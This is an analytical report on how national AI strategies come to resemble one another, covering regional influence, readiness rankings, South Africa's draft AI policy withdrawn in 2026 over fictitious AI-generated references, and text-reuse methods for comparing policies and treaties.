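Regional organisations can influence strategies without sending anyone to the drafting meetings. In 2018 the European Commission published its first policy document on AI, then a coordinated plan that encouraged member states to have national strategies by the middle of 2019. *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (af Malmborg and Trondal, 2023) examines how far this worked in the Nordic countries, using policy documents and interviews with people involved.

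One study found that Nordic documents had adopted key parts of the European Commission's language on AI, though to different degrees. The Commission influenced them through framing, which the study calls a "soft measure" that nudges governments to comply. Norway and Iceland are not in the EU, so the Commission's encouragement to member states did not bind them in any case. How much each country adopted depended on how it organises its administration and how much capacity it has. A ministry with its own specialists can presumably do more with an outside idea than one without.

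The Nordic study suggests that a regional body can set the question that national officials then answer. Something similar may be happening in Africa, where the African Union's 2024 continental strategy included a call to action to its member states. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) presents South Africa's draft policy as a step in line with that call. But such a call is a weak form of pressure, and a country loses little by declining it. Mali and Norway could both decline, but the harm to their reputations might differ, and drafting records would be needed to show whether anyone in the ministry had considered it.

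### Rankings that reward a published strategy

International rankings are a likely source of that concern about reputation. The best known of this kind is the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, the British consultancy whose scores appear in Kenya's strategy. The index rates how prepared governments are to use AI in public services.

The scoring method directly rewards having a strategy. In the editions from 2020 to 2024, a country's total was the average of three scores, for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government score was the average of four parts: vision, governance and ethics, digital capacity, and adaptability. For vision, a country received full marks if it had published a national AI strategy and half marks if it was preparing one.

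Publishing a strategy was worth up to about 8 points out of 100, a quarter of a third of the total. That is not much for a country near the top, but a government with a total of around 30, as many in sub-Saharan Africa had, could raise its score by about a quarter. The other ways of gaining points, such as better internet access or a larger technology industry, take years and a great deal of money. The mark for vision did not depend on whether the strategy had a budget, suited the country or led to anything. Oxford Insights revises its method from time to time, so the exact figures do not apply to later editions.

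Scoring countries on whether they have published an AI strategy gives governments an incentive to publish something quickly, and using a template is the quickest way to do that. There is a reasonable case for this scoring method. A published strategy is easy to verify in nearly 200 countries, and outsiders can learn something from it about a government's intentions. Judging the quality of each strategy would be slow and open to dispute.

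It is harder to establish whether governments respond to the incentive. Kenya's drafters used the index to describe their country's position, which shows that they had read it but not that they wrote the strategy to improve Kenya's ranking. Better evidence would be a cabinet paper that gave the ranking as a reason to publish, or a target for the country's place in the next edition. Many governments also had other reasons to act after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought AI to ministers' attention.

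Lists and maps create a simpler version of the same incentive. After South Africa withdrew its draft policy, it did not appear on the World Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*). Its universities, companies and power supply had not changed. The lists also don't always agree. In July 2025, Techpoint Africa counted South Africa among 17 African countries with an AI strategy or policy, although the government had published only a framework for one.

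### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's draft is the best documented recent failure in this field, and it is easy to misread as template copying. A presidential commission recommended an AI strategy in 2020, and the communications department published a policy framework in August 2024, which drew 32 submissions. By the time the department briefed Parliament on 24 February 2026, the draft had passed a socio-economic impact assessment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Cabinet approved it for public comment at meetings on 25 March and 1 April.

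The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) appeared in the Government Gazette on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. The draft describes its method as desk research, "benchmarking against international best practices" and consultation with universities, companies, civil society and other government departments. It names the African Union, the OECD and UNESCO among its influences.

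South Africa's reasons for having an AI policy fit several of the theories at once. It wanted to avoid falling behind other countries, which is competition. The document also says that global trends and the need to match international standards "are pushing South Africa to develop its own AI policies", which is close to emulation. The 2020 commission supplied a domestic reason, and the sections on apartheid, the Constitution and the country's 12 official languages are specific to South Africa.

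The drafters often borrowed openly. They organised their analysis with the Futures Triangle, an existing planning method for weighing the "push of the present", the "pull of the future" and the "weight of the past". They also quoted a long passage from the OECD's principles, in quotation marks and with a footnote. The passage includes language on misinformation and misuse that the OECD added or strengthened in 2024, so the drafters were working from the current text. The footnote gives only the address of the OECD's home page and no date, but a reader can still find the original.

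Other references in the draft were to sources that did not exist. On 24 April an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft, and the news site News24 reported the fake references the next day. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious. Some named real journals, including *AI & Society* and the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, whose editors confirmed that they had never published the articles.

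Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after its publication. He said that the failure was "not a mere technical issue" in a statement carried by SAnews, the government's news agency, in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, as SAnews reported in *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments.

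MPs questioned the department on 26 May. According to ITWeb, a South African technology news site, its director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told them that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She said the department had found where the fictitious references came from, but gave no details while an investigation continued. Malatsi admitted that nobody had verified each reference and that the department had no system for detecting undeclared use of AI. The department had suspended two officials, who some MPs feared would become scapegoats.

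### What the checks missed

The draft had gone through an impact assessment, a parliamentary briefing and Cabinet before anyone noticed the problem with the references. None of these steps obviously requires anyone to look up the sources. Malatsi said his department's internal checks had also missed the problem, according to The Star's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Outsiders found it within about two weeks of publication, which is a reason to publish drafts.

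Fictitious references are also the easiest kind of error for an outsider to prove. The draft contains other errors that can be found without a database. Its timetable has the policy being completed in the financial year 2025/26, which had ended ten days before publication. It cites papers on electricity meters and the Nepalese stock market to support its explanation of machine learning. It also states, without a reference, that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Checking only whether the cited sources exist would miss that claim.

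Malatsi defended the substance of the policy, telling MPs that much of it had not been widely contested before the discovery. But the public had seen the draft for only 16 of the planned 60 days, so the lack of wide opposition is weak evidence that the substance was sound.

He appointed an independent panel of seven, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, to advise on a new version. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, lists the panel's tasks, which include judging whether the withdrawn draft's positions are sound and fit "international best practice". The members can recommend removing whole sections, or recommend real publications to replace the fictitious ones. The second task is riskier because, if an official wrote a claim without evidence, finding a source afterwards makes the page look better without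 showing that the claim had any basis when the government adopted it.

The panel's mandate brings templates back in because the panel must judge the withdrawn draft partly by how closely it follows recognised practice abroad. To that extent, resemblance counts as a sign of quality. The Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf, 2026) instead asked for more transparency, scientific rigour and expert oversight.

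The timetable has slipped. In May the department planned to send the new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. By September Malatsi was promising to put it before Cabinet by the end of the financial year, in March 2027, according to *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026). Public comment will come only after that, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported, so a final policy before the middle of 2027 looks unlikely. When MPs asked about progress in November 2026, the officials rewriting the policy said they had no mandate to brief them, according to *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (TechCentral, 2026). The MPs' committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act.

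### Drafting with AI

None of this shows that South Africa copied a template. The scandal was about fictitious references, which aren't evidence of copying because they have no original to compare them with. Nobody involved accused the drafters of taking another country's policy, and the drafters attributed the parts that clearly come from elsewhere, such as the OECD passage.

It also doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the policy. Jordan-Dyani mentioned only editing. According to ITWeb, Malatsi told the National Assembly that officials had used generative AI "irresponsibly" during drafting, which could mean anything from polishing sentences to producing whole sections. The fictitious references show that someone failed to check the sources, but not who came up with the proposals.

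AI tools could still become a route for templates, in a way the older theories do not cover. Language models learn from published text, which probably includes many national strategies and the handbooks behind them. An official who asks a model for "a national AI strategy" with no local detail will probably get the usual pillars and principles, and perhaps an ambition to lead the region. Nobody would have chosen a template, and the official might believe the text was new. This resembles DiMaggio and Powell's normative isomorphism, with the model in place of shared professional training.

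This is a hypothesis, and South Africa's draft is not a test of it. A fair test would compare strategies written with and without AI help, or a model's first output with the final text. The same tools could also reduce borrowing. A small ministry could use one to summarise hundreds of consultation responses in several languages, or to check a draft for passages that match other strategies.

The problem extends beyond South Africa. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. The World Bank's handbook, which appears to mix up American and Brazilian policy, may be a related case.

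Prompts and chat histories now belong in the drafting record beside the minutes, because they help show how a strategy was written. Malatsi told MPs that officials who use AI must disclose it, and his department has adopted an internal policy on its use, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Naming the tool would help little unless the disclosure also covered what the official asked for and how much of the answer is still in the text.

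## Measuring how much of a text was borrowed

Few governments publish their drafting records, so researchers usually have only the finished documents to compare. Ninety-five strategies make 4,465 pairs, too many to read side by side, so researchers use software. Some programs look for *text reuse*, the same or nearly the same wording in two documents. Others score *semantic similarity*, or closeness of meaning. The two methods can give very different results for the same passages, as an invented example shows.

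Suppose one strategy contains the sentence "Ensure that AI systems are safe, secure and trustworthy for all citizens" and another contains "Ensure that AI systems are safe, secure and fair for all people". Most readers would suspect copying.

### How the methods work

**Shared word sequences.** The simplest method cuts each text into overlapping sequences of, say, three words, such as "ensure that AI" and "that AI systems". Each of the invented sentences has twelve words and therefore ten sequences. They share the first six. The *Jaccard score* is the number of sequences found in both texts divided by the number found in either. For these sentences it is 6 divided by 14 (10 + 10 − 6), or 0.43. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no sequence in common score 0.

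The researcher chooses the length of the sequences. Two officials may both write "AI systems are" by chance, but they will rarely write the same ten words in a row. Searching for long sequences therefore turns up fewer coincidences but misses lightly edited copying. The invented sentences share at most eight consecutive words, so a search for ten-word sequences would find nothing.

The Jaccard score also drops when the documents differ in length. If a government copied an entire ten-page statement of principles into a 200-page strategy, the two documents would score only about 0.05. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the shorter text would give 1, which makes more sense when looking for a template inside a longer document.

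**Word frequencies.** A method known as TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) ignores word order. It turns each document into a list of numbers, one for every word in the collection. Each number is the count of that word multiplied by a weight for rarity, commonly the natural logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain the word. In a collection of 95 strategies, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of 0, and a word that appears in five gets about 2.9. *Cosine similarity* then compares two lists, a and b:

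cosine = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if the documents use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no weighted words. Without the rarity weights, the two invented sentences score 10/12, or 0.83.

This method works even if a drafter has rearranged the source, but it loses the meaning that word order carries. *Measuring the Policy Content of Legislation* gives the example of a bill about "jails not hospitals", which such a program can't distinguish from one about hospitals and not jails.

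**Sequence alignment.** Biologists developed this method to compare genes. The usual version, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, finds the best-matching stretch in two texts and tolerates small differences. It adds points for each match and subtracts them for mismatches and gaps. The running score can't go below zero, so unrelated text before or after a copied passage doesn't lower that passage's score.

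If a matching word scores 2 points and a mismatch scores −1, the first eight words of the invented sentences score 16, the mismatch between "trustworthy" and "fair" subtracts 1, and "for all" adds 4. The alignment stops there, at 19, because including the last word would lower the score. A perfect copy would score 24. The results depend on the penalties, which the researcher sets.

A **sentence embedding** is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a sentence. Developers train the model to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, and cosine similarity measures how close two lists are. Embeddings are the best of these methods for spotting a paraphrase such as "The public must be able to rely on artificial intelligence without coming to harm". That sentence shares no words with the first invented one, so every method that compares words gives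 the pair a score of 0.

But an official who had never seen the first sentence could easily have written the paraphrase, so embeddings are better at finding agreement than borrowing. In *Policy Fragmentation or Institutional Alignment?*, Manikonda and Outlaw (2026) used embeddings to compare the AI policies of eight American business schools with those of their own universities. At six of the eight, the two policies differed.

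**Topic models** find groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "teacher", "school" and "curriculum", and describe each document as a mixture of those groups. They show what a strategy emphasises, but they are too coarse to identify a single borrowed proposal. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) cites a model of bills in the US Congress that worked best with 64 topics for 4,447 bills, or nearly 70 bills per topic.

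The next table compares the first invented sentence with three others. The third is a denial: "This strategy does not ensure that AI systems are safe, secure and trustworthy for all citizens".

| Compared with | Three-word sequences (Jaccard) | Word counts (cosine, no rarity weights) | Alignment (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The near copy | 0.43 | 0.83 | 19 |
| The paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The denial | 0.71 | 0.87 | 24 |

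The denial scores highest on every measure, so these measures are useful for detecting reused wording but not for judging whether two governments agree.

The choice of method can matter just as much for whole documents. Mahetaji, Zogheib and Spencer (2025), in *Intersections Between Government Data and AI Strategies*, compared the Canadian government's data and AI strategies for its public service. The similarity between the two was 0.81 on TF-IDF and 0.03 on topics. The researchers conclude that the documents use similar words but overlap little in content. Both scores are hard to interpret. One government wrote both texts, which would raise the TF-IDF score, and a topic model fitted to only two documents can easily give each its own topic, which would lower the topic score.

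Some analysts now ask a chatbot to compare policies instead, but Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that the answers vary with the prompt and the model. Their framework combines expert judgement with word frequencies, topic models and cosine similarity. It scores how strongly a proposal pursues aims such as national security or civil rights, and doesn't measure borrowing.

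### Tests on American bills

Researchers have tested text-reuse methods most thoroughly on legislation. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) studied where the contents of laws come from. They collected every published version of every bill in the US Congress of 2009–10, which contained 119,704 distinct sections, or 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections.

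They aligned only the 1.6 million pairs that shared at least five overlapping ten-word sequences. Three people labelled 3,400 of the alignments. Only about 16% contained a shared policy idea. The largest group was *boilerplate*, the standard wording that sets up a commission or requires a report.

After training a program to remove boilerplate, they treated any alignment that scored above 1,046 as a shared idea. This caught 97.3% of the shared ideas that people had identified (its *recall*), but only 65% of the alignments it flagged were shared ideas (its *precision*). Most of the rest were boilerplate that the program had missed. The recall figure also overstates how many shared ideas the method finds, because the labelled alignments had all passed the ten-word filter, which leaves out ideas that someone had rewritten in new words.

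Wilkerson and his co-authors then improved the filter and applied the method to the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills (232 in their discussion). Republicans, who all opposed the law, had sponsored roughly a quarter of those bills.

One matching passage requires employers to give nursing mothers break time. It closely resembles two identical bills from 2009, and Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored one of them, wrote on her website that the provision came from her bill. Without such evidence, the authors are careful about claiming influence. They write that "text reuse methods cannot establish causality" and that their claims about influence depended on assumptions and context.

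Linder and colleagues took the method to about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures. States have different names, numbering and formats, so a ten-word filter would have thrown out too much. They used a search engine to pick the 500 most similar bills for each one and aligned those, which produced about 225 million alignments. They also had a cheaper way of dealing with boilerplate. They compared the words in each alignment with those in a random sample of 1,000 others and lowered its score if the words were common:

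adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average cosine similarity to the sample)

Three checks supported the method. The first tested whether it could identify bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed together by subject. On a measure where random guessing scored 0.06 and a perfect method would score 1, alignment scored 0.17 and plain cosine similarity 0.15, a statistically significant but small difference. In the second, pairs of states with a history of following each other's policies had total alignment scores about 46% higher than other pairs. In the third, bills from politically similar sponsors had more text in common, though mainly among the highest-scoring pairs.

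High alignment scores reliably identified related bills, but many related bills scored low. A long matching passage in two national AI strategies is therefore good evidence of a textual link, but its absence does little to show that the governments worked separately.

### Tests on treaties

Treaties are closer to national strategies because governments write them. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, calculated the percentage of shared text for thousands of pairs of trade agreements. According to the abstract of their later article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), most agreements copy a sizeable majority of their content word for word from an earlier one. At least 100 take 80% or more of their content from a single treaty, and many of those take 95% or more.

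Copying was most common among governments with little capacity, which rely on existing templates, and among powerful states that want to spread their own rules. Both motives could apply to AI strategies, because a small ministry saves time by using a template and a large donor or international organisation gains influence by supplying one.

IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016) describes a comparison of 1,628 English-language investment treaty texts by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard score. Opinio Juris' *Computational Analysis of International Law* (2016) reports that rich countries had signed treaties that stayed close to their own model text, while poorer countries had signed treaties with varied wording. It concludes that rich countries tend to make the rules and developing countries tend to accept them.

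National AI strategies will probably show lower percentages of borrowed text than treaties and bills do. Lawyers have good reasons to repeat a clause exactly, because new wording may lead to new disputes. Officials who write a strategy can rephrase freely, so a method tuned to legal text may miss more of their borrowing.

### AI guidance for American schools

The closest test on AI policy so far is *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined the guidance that 35 US states and Puerto Rico had published by the end of August 2026, 36 documents with 1,539 pages in all. Shared wording is more likely in these documents than in national strategies because they cover one sector in one country, nearly all fall under the same federal privacy laws, and states can read one another's guidance without a translator.

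Two researchers answered 30 questions about each document, 28 of them yes-or-no questions such as whether it mentions rural pupils. They agreed on 86.3% of the answers before discussing them. They then used a language model to check all 1,080 answers. It flagged 145, and they accepted its correction for 60 of those. They also traced the sources each document cites and compared the wording.

Data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias each appear in 97% of the documents. "Personalised learning" and preparing pupils for work each appear in 86%, though the documents rarely explain what personalised learning would involve.

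The comparison of wording found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 practically identical sentences (cosine similarity of at least 0.98). Wyoming's guidance uses a template from the non-profit TeachAI word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template.

The figure of 6,239 is hard to interpret because the phrases overlap. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 ten-word phrases, so fewer than 70 such passages could produce the total. Some matches may also be quotations from the same law or the title of the same report. The 88 sentences and the Wyoming case are easier to interpret.

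Memon and colleagues then asked whether a state's priorities reflected its circumstances. They compared the states that mention a subject with those that don't, on measures such as the share of rural residents, spending per pupil, broadband access and the balance of parties in the legislature. Only one of the 16 comparisons showed a clear difference. The five states whose guidance discusses tribal or Indigenous communities had a median Native enrolment of 10.3%, against 0.4% in the others, though Alaska is not among the five. States that mention rural pupils were less rural than the others, but that difference could be chance.

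This is what one would expect if states had borrowed their priorities instead of deriving them from local needs, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 36 documents, only large differences will show up, and a yes-or-no code treats a passing mention the same as a whole chapter. Some subjects also matter everywhere. For example, a state could decide to protect pupils' data without following a template, especially when federal law already requires it.

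Of the 36 state documents, 28 cite TeachAI and 16 cite Code.org, an education non-profit that helped to launch TeachAI. But two-thirds of the 328 sources appear in only one document, and neighbouring states were no more likely than distant ones to share sources. Outside organisations had more influence as sources than as contributors. Of the 22 documents that credit contributors, 21 cite a non-profit but only seven name one among them.

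### What can distort the scores

Two texts can match because both drew on a third. The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a search tool built by the research programme Data Science for Social Good, found a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill almost identical to a 2012 Louisiana one. Wisconsin's legislators may have copied Louisiana's, or both may have used a model bill from a campaign group. The shared source can be very old. *Validation of automated dissimilarity in legal texts* (2024) mentions a trade clause from a 1778 treaty between the United States and France that has since spread to many other treaties.

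The obvious common sources for AI strategies are the OECD and UNESCO texts. A researcher can remove every passage that matches them and compare what is left. If two strategies still share unusual wording, one may have borrowed from the other, or both may have borrowed from an unidentified source.

Researchers who study legislation remove boilerplate or give it less weight, but this is risky with AI strategies. If every government repeats a phrase from a template, TF-IDF gives the words in that phrase a weight of zero, so the most widely borrowed wording would vanish from the results. It is better to base the weights on government plans on other subjects. "Key performance indicators" is common in all kinds of plans, so it would count for little, while "trustworthy AI" would still count.

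Many governments publish their strategies in languages other than English, and some provide an English version. Two translators may render the same French sentence differently, which hides copying. Machine translation can turn different originals into the same standard English. The investment-treaty project used only English texts, which avoids the problem but leaves out treaties that have no English version. For strategies, it would be safer to compare texts in the original language where possible, and otherwise to translate them all with the same system.

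Embedding models often place all their similarity scores in a narrow band, particularly for texts on the same subject. Two passages about AI skills may score quite high even if neither borrowed from the other, so a score of 0.8 means little by itself. Researchers need a baseline, such as pairs of passages on the same subject whose drafters cannot have seen each other's work, to measure how far a suspicious pair scores above it.

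**Text drafted by language models.** Officials who ask the same chatbot similar questions may receive similar sentences without having read any other strategy. In the school study, 11 of the 36 documents contain a disclosure of some AI use in their preparation, and AI use may have gone undisclosed in others. ChatGPT cannot have caused a match between two strategies from 2019, so older documents provide a useful comparison.

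### Who borrowed from whom

All these scores are the same whether text A is compared with text B or B with A. They can show that two texts are linked, but researchers need other evidence to tell which came first or whether both drew on a third.

Dates are the usual starting point. Allee and Lugg (2016) found that the ten trade agreements closest to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large Pacific trade deal, were all earlier US agreements. Because those agreements came first and the United States was party to all of them, it is reasonable to conclude that American wording shaped the new one.

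But publication dates can mislead about which text was the source. In 2008 Canada signed a trade agreement with Peru that included a "Schedule of Colombia", listing what Colombia would open to foreign suppliers. Allee and Elsig think this was a copying mistake. Canada was negotiating with Colombia around the same time and signed that agreement later in the year, so the probable source appeared after the copy. Strategies can also circulate as drafts for months before publication.

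Many documents cannot be dated precisely. In the school study, 72% of the documents had no version history, and the researchers sometimes could not establish when a state had released its guidance. Since they used only the latest versions, a passage in the guidance of a state that published early may have been added recently and copied from a state that published later.

**Citations** are a more direct measure, but they can overstate or understate borrowing. The school documents cite other states 61 times, but only eight of those citations acknowledge taking something specific, as when Wisconsin describes material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 are footnotes, reference-list entries or suggestions for further reading. Citations can also miss borrowing, and Memon and colleagues compared the wording because borrowers don't always cite their sources.

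Washington, Oregon and North Carolina receive many of the citations, partly because they published early and other states have had longer to cite them. Early publication doesn't fully explain the pattern, since California was the second state to publish and only four others cite it. One of the study's authors helped write Washington's guidance, as disclosed in the paper.

Mistakes and outdated details can be the best evidence of borrowing in a finished text. Nobody would independently decide to put a Colombian schedule in a Peruvian treaty. The World Bank's handbook lists apparently American policies under Brazil, so a strategy that repeated that listing would reveal its source. Outdated wording, such as the OECD's text without its 2024 additions, can also help identify a source.

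**Drafts and the drafters' own accounts** can settle cases that the finished text leaves open. A drafter may remember which document they worked from, as Maloney did with the nursing provision, but drafters have reasons to play down copying or to claim credit. Successive drafts are harder to dispute. If a passage appears in full overnight, after months of notes on other subjects, someone probably pasted it in. If a draft containing the sentence predates the supposed source, the drafters did not copy it from there.

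## What comparisons of national AI strategies have found

Researchers have often compared national AI strategies, but rarely by matching their wording. Most score the documents for themes, such as skills or ethics, and then look for countries with similar scores. These comparisons are good evidence of how far governments agree on what belongs in a strategy, but much weaker evidence of where they got their ideas.

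### Themes that almost every strategy includes

In one of the largest comparisons, Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They first read the documents to build a list of codes, divided into goals, approaches (the means of reaching the goals) and principles. They then reread the documents and copied out the text that supported each code. A strategy scores 1 for a code if any passage supports it and 0 if none does. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, counts as supporting research partly because it mentions new master's degrees in AI at Spanish universities.

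| Code | Type | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Build capacity through research and development | Goal | 56 |
| Build capacity through skills | Goal | 49 |
| Human dignity; diversity and inclusion | Principles | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation; legislation and regulation | Approaches | Fewer than 30 |
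| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Other researchers also found near-universal themes using different documents and methods. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Brookings Institution, 2023), Denford, Dawson and Desouza found research funding, schooling and higher education in all 34 plans they examined. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, compared the G20 and five other countries in 2024 and described research, skills, infrastructure and data as common to every strategy. An academic analysis of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021 found measures to train or attract skilled people in all of them.

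Faveri and Bhasin think the strategies are becoming more alike and that the process sped up after 2020, but their own totals leave little room for further convergence. Only three of the 74 documents lack support for research. Even if all three came out by 2020, at least 32 of the 35 documents (91%) published by then had it. By the same reasoning, at least 83% of the early documents already included ethical use. The yearly charts show raw counts, which also rise and fall with the number of strategies published, from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019 and 12 in 2024. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this but chose not to use percentages because some years have so few documents.

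Eight of the 74 documents date from 2017 and 2018, before the OECD adopted its Recommendation in May 2019, and at least five of those eight support research. Support for research, the most widely shared theme, is therefore older than the OECD Recommendation, the best-known template. The OECD's experts may have taken the theme from the early strategies or from ordinary innovation policy, under which governments have funded research for decades.

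Faveri and Bhasin's collection also includes only documents in English. They report excluding 11 strategies for language, but their appendix marks 20 countries as having a strategy in another language. If the appendix is right, the 74 documents come from only about 63 countries, because the collection counts updated strategies separately. A government that repeats its own earlier strategy would then add to the apparent agreement between countries. The excluded texts include six in Spanish from Latin America and the Caribbean, a region where other researchers have found signs of borrowing from Spain.

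### Same themes, different commitments

In the lower half of the table, the figure of 23 for human rights covers only strategies that make them a goal. The codebook has a separate code for human rights as a principle, so a strategy outside the 23 could still promise to respect them. National security may be rare because, as Faveri and Bhasin note, many governments deal with it in a separate defence or security strategy.

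Even so, governments often adopt the same general language but choose very different means of acting on it. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", a term from research on environmental policy. For example, the code for ethical use covers ten more specific codes, including privacy, transparency, explainability and human dignity, so a strategy with one paragraph on privacy can receive the same code as one with a full programme of safeguards.

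*National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026), a study for the Arab Monetary Fund, summarises a UNESCO review of 56 strategies from 2024. According to that summary, 81% mention higher education and 67% set aside money for things such as courses and research centres, but only 33% give universities a part in writing rules for data. Retraining for university teachers appears in 42% of the strategies from OECD countries and 18% of those from the Global South. Bendob also cites a 2025 study by Shi of 50 strategies, which found that only 13 countries, most of them in Europe, gave priority to training the workforce and backed it with clear objectives and measures.

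*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026), a political science conference paper, compares 25 countries of different regions and income levels on eight subjects, including regulation, public investment, skills and the environment. All 25 governments face the same issues, such as retraining workers and governing data, but they propose different solutions. Research and computing power receive steady attention, mostly through partnerships with companies. Support for firms that use AI varies much more, with some governments offering extensive subsidies, tax credits or purchasing rules and others barely mentioning them. On technical standards, a minority want to lead and most defer to existing international standards, which is an open form of borrowing. Radu also wrote a background paper on this subject for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's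 *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026).

Smaller comparisons also found variety. The World Bank (2021) reported a wide range of approaches to policy and regulation among 11 countries, with some governments directing the work more than others. Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, found considerable variation among 22 countries and the EU. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), which analyses how well objectives fit the instruments for reaching them, also found considerable variation, although its abstract gives the sample only as "15-20" strategies.

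None of these studies compares what governments later spent, and coding a planned research institute as present or absent does not show whether it has any funding. Comparing budgets would be the best test of whether two governments with the same pillar in their strategies have the same policy.

### Regional strategies and their members

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with the regional strategy covering the same countries, and found the closest match in Africa. The African Union's strategy and those of its members share an emphasis on growth, solving social problems, education, research, ethical use and data protection. Only two goals in the national strategies are missing from the African Union's. They attribute the match to many African governments using the regional strategy as a blueprint because they have little capacity to develop AI policy alone.

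This is plausible, since researchers who compared trade agreements also found the most copying among governments with little capacity, and Kenya's drafters described the African Union's strategy as a template. But the African Union published it in 2024, and Egypt already had a strategy by 2021. Where the national strategy came first, any influence ran from it to the African Union's, or both drew on an older source. Faveri and Bhasin also see Kenya's wish to become Africa's leading AI hub as a direct reflection of continental priorities, but a strategy written for all of Africa is an unlikely source for one country's ambition to outdo the rest.

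The method also tends to give higher scores to regional strategies that cover more subjects, because they have more to match in national strategies. The Nordic-Baltic strategy shares only five goals and ten approaches with its members' strategies. Faveri and Bhasin describe it as closer to a declaration of values than a plan for governing, so its low score may partly reflect how few commitments it makes, as well as how closely its members follow it.

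The EU falls between the two. The European Commission and EU member states both want to lead in AI, build skills and regulate the technology. The Commission gives more weight to diversity and inclusion than most members do, while members more often set goals on human rights and national security. The EU has stronger means of influencing its members than the African Union has, including binding laws and a coordinated plan, but its members still didn't adopt all its priorities, at least in their strategies.

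### Groups of similar countries

Several researchers have sorted countries into groups, and their groups do not agree.

In 2023 the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, published an analysis by J.P. Singh, Amarda Shehu and their doctoral students at George Mason University. They ran a topic model on 213 documents from 54 countries, including national plans and reports by ministries and commissions. They found that countries combine similar elements in different ways rather than following a single global approach, and they compare these elements to the clothes in a wardrobe. They identified groups of countries in the EU, Latin America and East Asia, and another around the United Kingdom.

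The Latin American group included Spain. In *Unpacking the 'AI wardrobe'*, an article for the OECD, the George Mason team suggests that governments learn from one another and that language and colonial history still affect whom they learn from. The Spanish plan is organised around broad objectives called *ejes* (axes), as are some Latin American plans. The team also noticed Spanish, Caribbean and Latin American officials at the same AI conference in 2023.

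Of all these comparisons, this one comes closest to tracing a template from one government to others, because it found both a similar layout and a known opportunity for contact. The evidence is still thin, since *eje* is a common word in Spanish-language planning, much like "pillar" in English, and the officials at the conference may have met after their plans were written. The team offers learning only as a hypothesis.

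The analysis of 31 strategies also found regional groups. Its researchers used hand coding and a topic model to identify three themes: developing AI, controlling it and promoting it. Most EU countries focused mainly on control. China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several formerly communist European countries emphasised development, and the United States, Britain and Ireland emphasised promotion.

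Denford and colleagues found more variation among countries. They scored 34 countries on six elements: data, algorithms, governance, building capacity, industry and public services. Each element has several components, such as ethics, bias, transparency and trust for algorithms. A clustering program used these components to rate each country high, medium or low on each element. The United States rated high on all six and Canada low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had matching profiles: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates.

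The three matching pairs are weak evidence for either copying or unusual variety. Six elements with three levels each allow 729 profiles, and the 34 countries make 561 pairs, so if every profile were equally likely, chance would produce fewer than one match. But some levels are much rarer than others, which makes matches by chance more likely. The scores also depend heavily on how many subjects a document covers. Canada, which published the first strategy, probably scored low because its strategy concentrated on research.

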